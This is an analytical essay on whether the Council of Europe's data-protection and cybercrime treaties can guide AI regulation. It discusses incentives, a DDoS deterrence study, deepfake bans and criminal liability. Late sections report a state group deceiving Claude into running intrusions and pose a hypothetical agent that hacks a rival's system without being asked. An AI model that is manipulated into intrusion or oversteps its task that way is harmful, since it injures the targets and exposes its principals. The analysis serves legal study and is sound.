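# Where data-protection and cybercrime treaties fail as models for governing AI

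## The two treaties and the case for copying them

Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention are treaties of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. Convention 108, from 1981, protects people whose personal data is processed by computer. The Budapest Convention, from 2001, commits states to outlaw the same computer crimes and to help each other investigate them. European governments led the drafting of both, yet both now bind states in Africa and Latin America, and the Budapest Convention has parties on every inhabited continent. Supporters of an international treaty on artificial intelligence often cite this spread as evidence that a regional body can write rules for a new technology that the rest of the world will adopt. The strength of that evidence depends on whether rules for AI would require the same things of states as these two treaties do.

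### How a state joins

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and larger, with 46 member states, including Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. It cannot legislate for them, but it can draft treaties. Its Committee of Ministers, where each member government has one seat, adopts a treaty and opens it for signature. Each state then decides whether to join.

A state that signs a treaty expresses support for it and an intention to ratify it. The treaty's duties bind the state only after ratification, when the government has obtained whatever approval its constitution requires and deposits a formal document with the Council of Europe. A state that did not sign can usually accede instead, which has the same effect in one step. Once the treaty is in force, a state that has ratified or acceded is a party to it. The treaty's text sets how many ratifications bring it into force.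 The data treaty required ratification by five member states, then a wait of about three months.

Years can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. Ireland signed the Budapest Convention in 2002 and still has not ratified it. The United States was among the first to sign the AI Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights, but has not ratified it. The European Union became the first to ratify it on 15 May 2026, according to *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), the monthly log of the Council's Treaty Office.

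Non-members of the Council of Europe can join both of the older treaties, but only conditionally. A government seeking to join the Budapest Convention writes to the Council's Secretary General once it has at least drafted a law to carry out the treaty. According to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025), the Council then examines the candidate's criminal law and human rights safeguards, every existing party must consent, and the Committee of Ministers must approve by a two-thirds majority. The convention is therefore "open to any state" only if no current party objects. Papua New Guinea, the latest to finish the process, acceded on 6 May 2026, and the treaty took effect there on 1 September (Council of Europe, *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026).

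### Convention 108: principles for personal data

Convention 108 requires each state that joins to write a set of principles into its own law, which then binds whoever processes personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. An organisation must obtain data fairly and lawfully, store it for specified purposes, hold no more than those purposes need, keep it accurate and secure, and stop holding it in identifiable form once the purpose has lapsed. National law must provide extra safeguards for some kinds of data, such as records of health, religion, political opinion or criminal convictions. Individuals have the right to learn whether a file on them exists, to see what is in it, and to have it corrected or erased if the holder broke the rules.

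Nothing in these principles mentions a particular machine. Their drafters had mainframes in mind, and the same sentences apply to a phone.

Convention 108's rules on cross-border data flows give states a reason to join. Under Article 12, a party may not block transfers of personal data to another party on privacy grounds alone, apart from narrow exceptions. A state that adopts the common principles can therefore expect to receive data from the other parties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation adds another incentive by directing the European Commission to take accession to the convention into account when it decides whether a foreign country protects data well enough to receive it freely from the EU.

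At the start of 2025, Convention 108 had 55 parties: all 46 Council of Europe member states, eight countries in Africa and Latin America, and Russia, which stayed in the treaty after the Council expelled it in 2022. The Council's *national information* page lists the United States, Canada and Japan only as observers. Russia's inclusion is a reason to be careful with such counts, because they include every state that has accepted the treaty's duties, whether or not it carries them out.

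The Council of Europe's *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), or Convention 108+, modernises and tightens the original Convention 108. It covers the processing of personal data in the public and private sectors, except for purely personal or household use. A state must have its implementing law in force by the time it ratifies, and must agree to let a committee evaluate its measures. The convention needs 38 ratifications and is not yet in force. Moldova's, in May 2026, was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

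### The Budapest Convention: offences, powers and a telephone network

Where Convention 108 regulates a kind of information, the Budapest Convention starts from a list of acts. Articles 2 to 10 require each party to make them crimes:

- illegal access to a computer system, and illegal interception of data in transit;
- interference with data, and interference with the working of a system;
- making or supplying tools for these offences;
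- computer-related forgery and computer-related fraud;
- child sexual abuse material, and copyright infringement on a commercial scale.

Articles 14 to 21 require parties to give their police and courts the power to order a provider to preserve data before someone deletes it, to make a company or person hand data over, to search and seize computers, and to collect traffic data or intercept content in real time. Article 15 subjects these powers to human rights safeguards and proportionality. The powers extend to electronic evidence of any crime, such as a text message in a murder case.

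The third part covers cooperation between states, which relies on the other two. Suppose a ring in one party's territory uses computer fraud to empty bank accounts in another's. The victims' police call the contact point that Article 35 requires every party to staff around the clock. Under Article 29, the contact point arranges for the local provider to preserve its logs while the victims' government prepares a request for mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. The state that receives the request uses its domestic powers to obtain the logs, then sends them on. Many states help only when the act would also be a crime under their own law, a condition called dual criminality, and the common list of offences exists largely to meet it.

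The parties meet in the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which assesses how states apply the treaty and adopts guidance notes on how its text covers new methods of cybercrime. A timeline in the Council of Europe's *Milestones* lists a note on ransomware from November 2022. The committee did not need to amend the treaty to cover ransomware, because locking a victim's files and demanding money already involved illegal access, interference and fraud or extortion.

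The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a leaflet for governments considering accession, lists 82 parties as of July 2026. They include 45 Council members, all except Ireland, and 37 non-members, among them Brazil, Nigeria, Japan, the Philippines and the United States. Two more states had signed and 13 had been invited to accede. China, India and Russia are not parties, and Propp and Kennedy-Mayo think they are unlikely to join. Some governments in the Global South resist the treaty partly because they regard it as a European text that they had no hand in writing. South Africa did take part in the talks and signed in 2001, but later declined to ratify over concerns about sovereignty.

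The UN General Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. It is open to all UN members and needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The three are Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). China, India and Russia have signed, and the United States has not. Governments are already arguing over a protocol that would add further offences, some concerning AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) object in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that no one has yet tried out the convention in practice.

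### The case for the precedent

People who argue for copying the two treaties are mostly arguing for the AI Convention, and they cite three features that it shares, or is meant to share, with the older treaties.

One feature worth copying is wording that does not depend on current technology. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, argued in *TIME* magazine that laws on AI "cannot apply only to the AI we know today", a passage that a Council leaflet reprints. The Council's answer is to regulate effects rather than devices. Its overview of its AI work describes the AI Convention as essentially technology-neutral. The overview makes a stronger claim for the Budapest Convention, that its neutral wording lets its offences apply to current and future technologies, including AI. This argument is good within limits. A criminal who uses a chatbot to commit fraud still commits computer-related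 fraud, so a prosecutor need not wait for a new treaty.

Another argument for copying the treaties is that they are open to non-members. In the speech *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Juncher (2024), a Council of Europe director, holds that national or even regional rules cannot deal with AI effectively, and that companies working across borders need a level legal playing field. Juncher sees a treaty that non-members may negotiate and join as a way to provide it. Eleven states from outside the Council, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, took part in the AI talks as observers, alongside 68 representatives of civil society, industry, academia and international organisations. Their participation partly answers the persistent complaint about who wrote the cybercrime treaty, although China, India and Russia were again absent.

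Hoxtell (2025) argues in *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, that Convention 108+ and the Budapest Convention show that Council of Europe treaties can reach well beyond Europe, and that this track record made the Council a compelling place to negotiate on AI. Membership understates that reach, because a state can copy a treaty without joining it. About 85 percent of the world's states have drawn on the Budapest Convention's structure or concepts in their own laws, according to a Council report summarised in CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

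Even the rival UN convention takes over most of the Budapest Convention's text, according to the article-by-article comparison in the Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024). Russia had pressed for a UN convention as an alternative to the Budapest one, and Western states at first opposed the idea. The offences in Articles 7 to 14 of the UN draft are more or less those in Articles 2 to 9 of the Budapest Convention, and the investigative powers and 24/7 network also follow it. The Council is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but readers can check its comparison against the two texts. More than ten further countries joined the Budapest Convention during the UN negotiations.

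So there is good evidence that rules made in Strasbourg can spread to other countries, but it doesn't show why these rules spread. If states joined because these particular treaties required little of them and gave them something they wanted, the record is good evidence that AI rules with the same balance of demands and benefits would spread too, but weak evidence that rules with a different balance would.

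### Harmonization and restraint

The political scientist Arthur Stein explained the relevant difference in *Coordination and Collaboration*, a 1982 article on why states create international regimes. Stein argued that in some situations states mainly want to avoid a clash, and any of several common rules would do. Stein called the solution coordination. In other situations, all states would gain if they all held back, but each is tempted to let the others hold back alone. Those situations require collaboration, which is much harder to sustain.

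In a coordination problem, two states must choose between two legal standards, A and B, and each scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both choose A, the first state gets 4 and the second 3; if both choose B, the scores are reversed; if they choose differently, each gets 1. They may disagree about which standard to pick, but once the first state has settled on A, the second gets 3 by matching it and 1 by refusing. The second state therefore has no reason to cheat, and the agreement needs no outside enforcement.

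Now suppose the choice is whether to hold back from some profitable or militarily useful activity. If both parties hold back, each gets 3. If one goes ahead while the other holds back, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both go ahead, each gets 2. Each party does better by going ahead whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the other goes ahead. Both therefore go ahead and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to escape it has to spell out what counts as cheating, and it needs verification, meaning procedures that let one party check, without relying on trust, whether another is keeping the agreement.

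A harmonization treaty, which commits states to adopt similar domestic laws, is usually close to the first situation. A restraint agreement, under which states forgo something each would otherwise gain from doing, belongs to the second. The fit is imperfect because a country could profit from lax privacy law by attracting data processors, or save money by ignoring other countries' requests for evidence, so states have some temptation not to cooperate under both of the Council's treaties. The treaties counter this mostly by rewarding membership. Parties to Convention 108 get freer data flows, while parties to the Budapest Convention get faster help with their own cases and a seat on the committee. States that ask to join the Budapest Convention may also get priority for training and technical assistance.

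Neither treaty requires a government to give up much that it values for its own security. Article 9 of Convention 108 allows departures from the principles where state security requires them. The Budapest Convention's offences cover acts committed "without right", and its official commentary says they leave a government's lawful conduct in the name of national security unaffected, so a party can outlaw hacking by criminals and keep its own intelligence service's hackers. The convention's leaflet for prospective members says that, after more than twenty years' experience, "there are no disadvantages in joining this treaty". This is promotional, but it is believable for a harmonization treaty in a way it would not be for an arms control agreement.

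### What a treaty on AI would be about

General-purpose AI models raise harder questions for a treaty than systems that do one job, such as reading number plates. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. It is a very large collection of numbers, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model accurately predicts its training data (mostly text, often images and code as well). Further training then makes it follow instructions. Because the developer trains for broad ability and does not program each function, the same model can draft a contract, look for flaws in software or write a convincing fraudulent email, and the developer learns some of what it can do only by testing it afterwards. The usual measure of training effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).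 The largest training runs are so expensive that only a few organisations attempt them. These organisations are called frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models of their time. The finished model is a file that its owner can keep on private servers and sell access to, or publish for anyone to download and alter.

Drafters of an AI treaty can regulate what people do with a model, much as the Budapest Convention regulates what people do with computers, or they can regulate the model itself by setting who may train it, how large it may be, and what tests it must first pass. Drafters of the earlier treaties did not face this choice in the same form. Technology-neutral wording works well for rules about what people do with a model. It doesn't help with rules about the model itself, because those rules have to describe the technology and are not based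 on an existing wrong such as fraud or trespass.

Whether the older treaties are a sound precedent for a given AI rule comes down to four conditions.

The incentives to join must be similar. A state should gain from membership even if it is selfish and expects others to be selfish too, as it does when joining gives it evidence or data it could not otherwise get. If a state would gain more by staying out while others comply, the rule is a restraint agreement, and the number of parties to the Budapest Convention is weak evidence that the rule would succeed.

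The rule must also cover something that can be defined. "Personal data" and "illegal access" are imprecise at the margins, but courts in dozens of countries have applied them, and they have remained usable through several generations of hardware. In an AI treaty, a term such as "dangerous model" would have to be as workable and as durable.

A treaty creates duties between states, and each state can enforce rules only against the people, companies and equipment within its power. So national authorities must be able to reach the actors the treaty is meant to govern, whether that means a bank that has an office and could lose its licence, a developer on another continent, or someone running a downloaded file at home.

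Finally, breaches must be tolerable. Data leaks and online fraud continue under both treaties, but the treaties are still worth having because each prosecution or correction does some good, even if other cases are missed. The same reasoning holds for many harms from AI. It fails for catastrophic risk, meaning irreversible harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control, because a single breach could do more harm than all earlier compliance had prevented.

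## Denial-of-service attacks: what the cybercrime treaty achieved

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, someone directs so much traffic at a website or network that ordinary users can't reach it. Some attackers want to silence the target, and others demand money to stop. The Budapest Convention's offence of interfering with a computer system covers these attacks. Police often need the convention's cooperation rules to investigate them, because the attacker, the machines sending the traffic and the target may all be in different countries.

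Denial-of-service attacks are a reasonable place to look for any benefit states get from joining the convention. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) looked for one using records of attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008.

### How the study worked

The data cover only attacks in which the sender forged random return addresses. The victim's computer replies to those addresses, so researchers who monitor unused parts of the internet can pick up stray replies and identify the victim. The data therefore show where the targets are, but not where the attackers are. For each country and day, the study counted the addresses under attack in proportion to the number of internet hosts, or connected computers, in that country.

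The study counted a country as enforcing the convention once it was in force there, whether or not the police ever used it. The convention came into force in 23 countries during the period. Of the other 83 countries, 46 adopted their own cybercrime laws without ratifying it.

Hui and colleagues then compared attacks on countries before and after the convention took effect there with attacks on countries where it had not. They controlled for fixed differences between countries, worldwide swings on particular days and each country's own trend, as well as domestic cybercrime laws, income, unemployment, internet use and the quality of government. They estimated that enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. According to a summary from HKUST, Hui's university, they estimated that this could have meant 96 fewer victim computers per country per day.

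The effect took time to appear. In 2004, when the convention had just come into force for a handful of states, those states had about 28% more attacks than the model would otherwise predict. There was no clear difference in 2005, and from 2006 the parties had between 22% and 34% fewer attacks. The effect also grew with time since each country joined, from a fall of about 19% in the first year to 67% in the fourth, although fewer countries had been parties long enough to be included in the later figures.

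In another test, Hui and colleagues compared only the countries where the convention took effect in 2006 with countries that stayed out, before (2004–05) and after (2007–08). They found a fall of about 44%. The estimates are mostly in the same direction but vary a lot in size.

### Reservations, networks and displacement

A state that joins a treaty can sometimes make a reservation, a formal statement that it will not accept a particular duty in full. Twelve of the 23 countries had done so. Among countries that made no reservations, attacks fell by as much as 68.7%, according to HKUST. The researchers found no comparable fall where the reservations concerned international cooperation.

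One reservation, which lets a country refuse some foreign requests to preserve stored data, was associated with significantly more attacks. The authors conclude that attackers worry about police forces working together and exploit gaps in that cooperation. This is plausible, but Article 29 of the convention allows the reservation only for offences outside the treaty's own list, which includes denial-of-service attacks. A state that made the reservation was still legally required to preserve evidence of those attacks. The reservation may therefore have been a sign that a government was generally slow to help, rather than the reason attackers felt safe.

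The paper also reprints posts from a hacker forum. One poster recommends relaying traffic through a company in another country, because that company doesn't have to obey the investigators. Another explains dual criminality, and others insist that nobody ever gets caught. The paper includes these posts as illustrations, so they don't show how common each view was, but some would-be attackers were clearly thinking about borders.

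The researchers measured what share of each country's network connections led to countries enforcing the convention. For a country that was itself enforcing it, a larger share was associated with fewer attacks. This network effect did not appear for connections to countries that merely had their own cybercrime laws, which is some evidence that cooperation mattered and not just having a law.

Countries outside the convention received more attacks when a larger share of their connections were to enforcing countries. In this displacement effect, some attackers seem to have responded to the treaty by choosing targets elsewhere. Png, Wang and Wang (2008), in *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, had already found that enforcement in the United States shifted where attacks came from, with more launched from other countries.

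### How far to trust the estimate

The headline figure may partly reflect attacks that moved to other countries. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 attacks a month and one of them joins the convention. If joining only moves ten of its attacks to the other country, the member now has 90 and the outsider 110. The member has 18% fewer attacks than the outsider, but the total is unchanged. Comparing members with outsiders therefore can't separate attacks that were prevented from attacks that went elsewhere, and the study itself describes the overall deterrent effect of piecemeal enforcement as ambiguous at best.

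Governments also choose when to ratify, and one that ratifies may be hiring specialist police or pressing internet providers to filter traffic at the same time. The model adjusts for new laws but not for police budgets. Political scientists have debated this problem for years. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can both attract states already inclined to comply and constrain states once they join. A fall in attacks after ratification may therefore combine the two effects.

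*Cyber Attacks* (2009), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, Wang and Kim, studied where attacks originated, using data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007. Signing the convention was associated with a fall of roughly 16% to 25% in attacks from a country, while ratification and entry into force had no significant effect. Wang and Kim attribute the lack of a significant effect to overlap between the variables and too few observations. But a signature alone doesn't bind a state, so at least part of the fall probably came from other things those governments were doing, which is a reason to take selection seriously.

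The treaty also did not stop denial-of-service attacks from growing. *Millions of Targets Under Attack*, by Jonker, King and colleagues, describes them as having rapidly increased in frequency and intensity. The result from 2004–2008 is that parties suffered fewer attacks than they otherwise would have. It covers only one kind of attack in the convention's first years, so I would not extend it to computer crime in general.

 

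### Why staying out of the cybercrime treaty is costly

A government deciding whether to join benefits if attackers give up or if they move to other countries, so the difference between deterrence and displacement matters less to it than to a researcher. The countries that stay out receive some of the attacks that members avoid. As more states join, fewer targets remain outside, so displacement should put more pressure on each remaining state to join. A treaty that displaces attacks in this way can grow without anyone punishing the states that refuse.

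It is unclear whether governments joined for this reason, because Hui and colleagues measured attacks, not motives. A state could also get some protection from its own legislation, since additional domestic cybercrime laws went with fewer attacks in most of their tests. Training and help with investigations may have mattered more to Benin, Fiji and Kiribati, which were among the states whose accession a Council of Europe committee welcomed in 2024. The prospect of displaced attacks did not persuade Russia, which tried to replace the convention, as Just Security reports. Avoiding displaced attacks is probably one of several incentives to join, and probably not strong enough to persuade a determined opponent.

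### Why displacement may work the other way for AI

No government wants more denial-of-service attacks, but many want more AI developers. Suppose ten countries forbid companies to train very capable models until outside testers have approved their safety plans, and an eleventh has no such rule. A developer that moves there brings investment, skilled staff and tax revenue. If criminals later use its model to attack hospital computers, the hospitals could be in any of the eleven countries. The eleventh country gets most of the gain and only part of the risk, and becomes more attractive to developers each time another country adopts the rule.

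This applies only to rules that make development more expensive. If countries cooperate against people who use AI for fraud, the fraudsters may turn to victims in countries outside the agreement, which would again give those countries a reason to join. Frontier developers are also hard to move because they need data centres, a great deal of electricity, advanced chips and researchers willing to relocate, so a modest testing requirement may not be worth escaping.

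Supporters of regulation have a stronger reply, that a rule can apply where a model is sold instead of where it is developed. If the ten countries refuse to let anyone sell an untested model to their residents, a developer in the eleventh must still meet their standard or lose those customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European Union's version of this power the Brussels effect. Companies that want European customers follow European rules, and often find it cheaper to apply them everywhere than to maintain two versions of a product. If the market covered by the rule is large enough, the eleventh country gains little by staying out.

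Companies' behaviour so far partly supports this reply. Google left the EU out when it expanded its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023, then launched it there in July after discussions with the Irish privacy regulator. Apple said in June 2024 that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, citing competition law, but brought them to European iPhones the following spring. Both companies evidently thought the market was worth some trouble. Meta went further in July 2024, saying it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable.

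In each of these cases a company changed where or when it offered a product, not where it developed one, so the cases are poor evidence that laboratories are relocating. The companies' explanations also deserve some caution, because all three had an interest in lighter rules. But the cases do show the limits of regulating through market access. Meta still trained the models it withheld from Europe. A sales rule can influence a developer that needs the customers, but it has little effect on one that gives them up, uses a model only internally or works for its own government.

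### What other treaties suggest

Market access also matters in trade, the field where treaties have the best record. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, published a synthesis of 224 studies that had measured the effects of international treaties. A meta-analysis combined the results of the 82 studies that reported enough detail. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* explains that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect overall. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour.

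Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Mathieu Poirier, a member of the team, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. A likely reason is that a trade partner can already respond to a broken promise by closing its own market.

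On this evidence, the Budapest Convention should have had little effect, because it is not a trade treaty and has no financial penalties for parties that fail to cooperate. But like a trade agreement, it gives members something useful, in this case evidence and quicker help from one another. That may be why it could reduce attacks on its members without sanctions. A treaty that asked states to hold back AI development would offer no such benefit unless its drafters added one, for instance by reserving access to markets or advanced chips for states that complied.

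The two bodies of evidence differ on timing. Hui and colleagues found that the cybercrime treaty's effect grew in the years after it came into force. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports much smaller effects at ratification than at signing, and none at entry into force. Hoffman's team suggests negotiations themselves change behaviour, through publicity and contact between officials. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change course.

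There are good reasons not to judge any particular treaty by the synthesis. Its research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included outcomes as different as trade flows, health and economic growth. To combine them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This puts changes in tariffs and child mortality on one scale. But a z-statistic reflects how precisely researchers measured an effect as well as its size, so a small effect in a huge dataset can score higher than a large effect in a small one.

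Even the success of trade treaties depends on what researchers measure. *Big Treaties, Small Effects* examines 27 agreements that the United States made under a 1934 trade law. The agreements did not raise total American imports from the partner countries, but they greatly increased imports of particular goods. The finding on enforcement mechanisms also needs careful interpretation, because states may accept sanctions mainly where they already expect to comply. If so, adding the same sanctions to an AI treaty could keep reluctant states from joining at all.

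## Intrusions and sexual deepfakes made with AI: what criminal offences reach

To convict someone of an offence on the Budapest Convention's list, a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed a specific act with the required state of mind. Two current uses of AI show how much the list's wording covers. A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image, made with AI, of a real person who never posed for it. In an AI-run intrusion, someone sets an AI agent to break into other people's computers. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a long task with little supervision.

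### Sexual deepfakes and the law on images

Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (the Budapest Convention, 2001) requires parties to outlaw producing child sexual abuse material for distribution by computer, as well as offering, sending, obtaining or possessing it. Its definition includes "realistic images representing a minor", so prosecutors do not have to show that a real child was filmed or photographed. The article therefore covered synthetic images two decades before AI made them easy to produce.

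However, parties may opt out of the rules on realistic images and of those on obtaining and possessing material. A government can therefore ratify the convention and leave synthetic images legal. Similarly, Article 14 of the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime lets a state limit the offence to material that represents an existing person. A deepfake of a real child would still be illegal in that state, but an image of an invented child might not be.

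The Budapest Convention has no offence covering intimate images of adults, and its other offences are a poor fit for sexual deepfakes. Article 7, on forgery, covers false data only if the offender intends someone to rely on it for legal purposes, as with an AI-made passport scan used to open a bank account. Article 8, on fraud, requires a loss of property. It might cover a blackmailer who used a deepfake to extract money, but not someone who passed one round an office to humiliate a colleague.

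States find it hard to agree on offences about content. According to the Council of Europe's official commentary, the drafters also discussed outlawing racist propaganda but could not agree, because some delegations objected on free-speech grounds. The subject went into a separate protocol in 2003, which the United States has never joined.

Intimate images have proved less divisive. Article 16 of the UN convention requires states to outlaw distributing an intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, and the General Assembly adopted the text without a vote, even though its members disagree about most questions of online speech.

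It is doubtful, though, that Article 16 covers deepfakes. It defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" that was "private at the time of the recording", and a deepfake of someone who never undressed for a camera does not record a private moment. Marotta and Madnick (2025), in *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, think the article could extend to AI-generated pornography. A court could agree, because the definition includes recordings "made by any means", but courts often read criminal laws narrowly, so it could just as well acquit. The article also covers only distribution, so it does not make it an offence to create an image and keep it.

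Legislators can fix this with a few words. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to share manipulated sexual images of a person without their consent where serious harm is likely. The Budapest Convention's powers to collect electronic evidence can already help police find out who posted a deepfake. A common offence would still be useful, because many states help foreign investigations only when the act is also a crime under their own law.

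### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

A nudification app generates a fake nude from a photograph of a clothed person. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans these apps by amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

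A supplier whose app has another purpose also breaks the ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, users can get them without significant technical modification, and the supplier lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company with a general image generator could therefore be liable even if it never wanted anyone to misuse it.

The regulation's preamble suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering what it produces. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. The preamble also makes clear that companies may keep developing the technical ability to generate images.

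The ban is a product rule, and breaking it carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to users as well as suppliers, but only if they set out to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a user (a "deployer") excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so deepfakes made in that capacity are a matter for the criminal law.

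On the afternoon of the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable from the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. One afternoon is too short to judge a law, but it would not be surprising if the operator within easiest reach of an EU authority was the first to comply.

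Regulators can also put pressure on the companies that lead users to the apps. As the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. All of these services have a large European business to protect, which an anonymous website may not have.

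The United Kingdom has created new offences covering nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance on them for police officers. The Budapest Convention does not require such offences, because its offence for tools, Article 6, covers only those for illegal access, interception and interference with data or systems. Prosecutors would have to charge a person who supplies software for making abuse images with aiding the offence in Article 9, and Article 11 requires proof that the supplier intended that offence to happen.

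Even with these gaps, sexual deepfakes suit the Budapest approach well. The victim is identifiable, the image itself is evidence, and it is usually clear whether the victim consented. Governments also give up very little by outlawing the images, so they have no strong reason to stay out while others comply.

### Two reports of AI-run intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on an operation it had detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and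 that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The operators had misled the model about the purpose of the work. The model also made mistakes, and sometimes reported finding secrets that were public. These figures come from Anthropic alone, which had an interest in showing how capable its model was and how well the company had responded.

A year later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind.

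### Access "without right"

Article 2 of the Budapest Convention makes it an offence to enter any part of a computer system intentionally and without right. Because the convention's wording is technology-neutral, a criminal who tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network commits the same offence as one who types the commands.

AI systems can also be the targets of these offences. Someone who breaks into a developer's servers to copy a model commits illegal access, and someone who secretly alters its training data commits data interference under Article 4. The existing wording covers both acts because a model and its training data are computer data.

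Access is an offence only if it is "without right", so people who have permission do not commit one. If a bank hires a firm to test its defences with an AI agent, the bank has authorised the access and nobody commits an offence. The Council of Europe's commentary treats a public website as open to anyone, including the automated programs that were already collecting web pages in 2001, so using an agent to read public pages is usually not an offence either.

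A party may narrow the offence further, for example by requiring that the intruder got past a security measure or had a dishonest purpose. If an AI agent entered an unprotected database, one country might therefore investigate it as an offence while another would not.

The espionage group's actions would be illegal access in any country that has copied Article 2, so the definition was not the main difficulty. But China is not a party to the convention, and even a party would be unlikely to hand over evidence about an operation its own government had ordered. The convention sets no limits on states' own cyber operations.

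### Intent when an agent chooses the method

The offence also has to be intentional, and the commentary leaves the exact meaning of that word to national law. The attackers in the cases that Anthropic and the National Cyber Security Centre described meet this requirement because they wanted to get into other people's computers, even though they left most of the steps to a machine.

The requirement of intent becomes a problem when an AI agent breaks into a system without being asked to. Suppose a manager at a wholesaler tells an agent to find out what competitors charge. The agent discovers a weakness in a rival's ordering system, gets in and copies the price list. The wholesaler had no right to that access, but the manager did not intend it. A prosecutor cannot charge the agent either, because criminal law applies to people and organisations.

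The manager might still be guilty in some countries. German law can treat a person as acting intentionally if they recognised that a result was possible and accepted it. A manager who had seen the agent break into systems before and ran it again could meet that test. In England, the basic hacking offence requires that the person meant to secure access and knew it was unauthorised, which would be harder to prove. The same facts could therefore be a crime in one country that has joined the treaty and lawful in another, and police in the rival's country might then have trouble getting evidence from abroad.

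### Developers, publishers and the tools offence

Anyone trying to hold a model's maker responsible for an intrusion would probably start with Article 6. It covers making, selling or distributing a device, including a computer program, that is "designed or adapted primarily" for one of the offences in Articles 2 to 5. The supplier must also intend that someone use it for such an offence. A separate paragraph protects tools for authorised security testing.

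The developer of a general-purpose AI model passes both tests easily. It designed the model to do many things, of which breaking into computers is at most one, and it does not want customers to commit crimes. This holds even if the model is better at hacking than any specialised criminal tool. Because "primarily" refers to how a tool's uses compare with one another, a model can become more dangerous and stay outside the offence as long as it also becomes more useful in other ways.

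Much the same applies to a company that publishes open weights, which let anyone download the model. The company may be almost certain that some downloaders will misuse it, but most legal systems don't treat knowing this about unidentified strangers as intending it. Aiding and abetting under Article 11 has the same limit, since the helper must intend that the crime be committed.

Article 6 does cover some people in the AI supply chain. Someone who retrains an open model mainly for breaking into computers and sells it to criminals has adapted a program primarily for crime and intends it to be used that way. The article also covers selling passwords and access codes for illegal access. This includes selling stolen logins to a commercial AI service, because the buyers enter the AI company's computers without right. A dealer who opened the accounts legitimately and resold them against the company's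 terms would be harder to convict. Parties may opt out of most of Article 6, but they must outlaw the sale of access codes.

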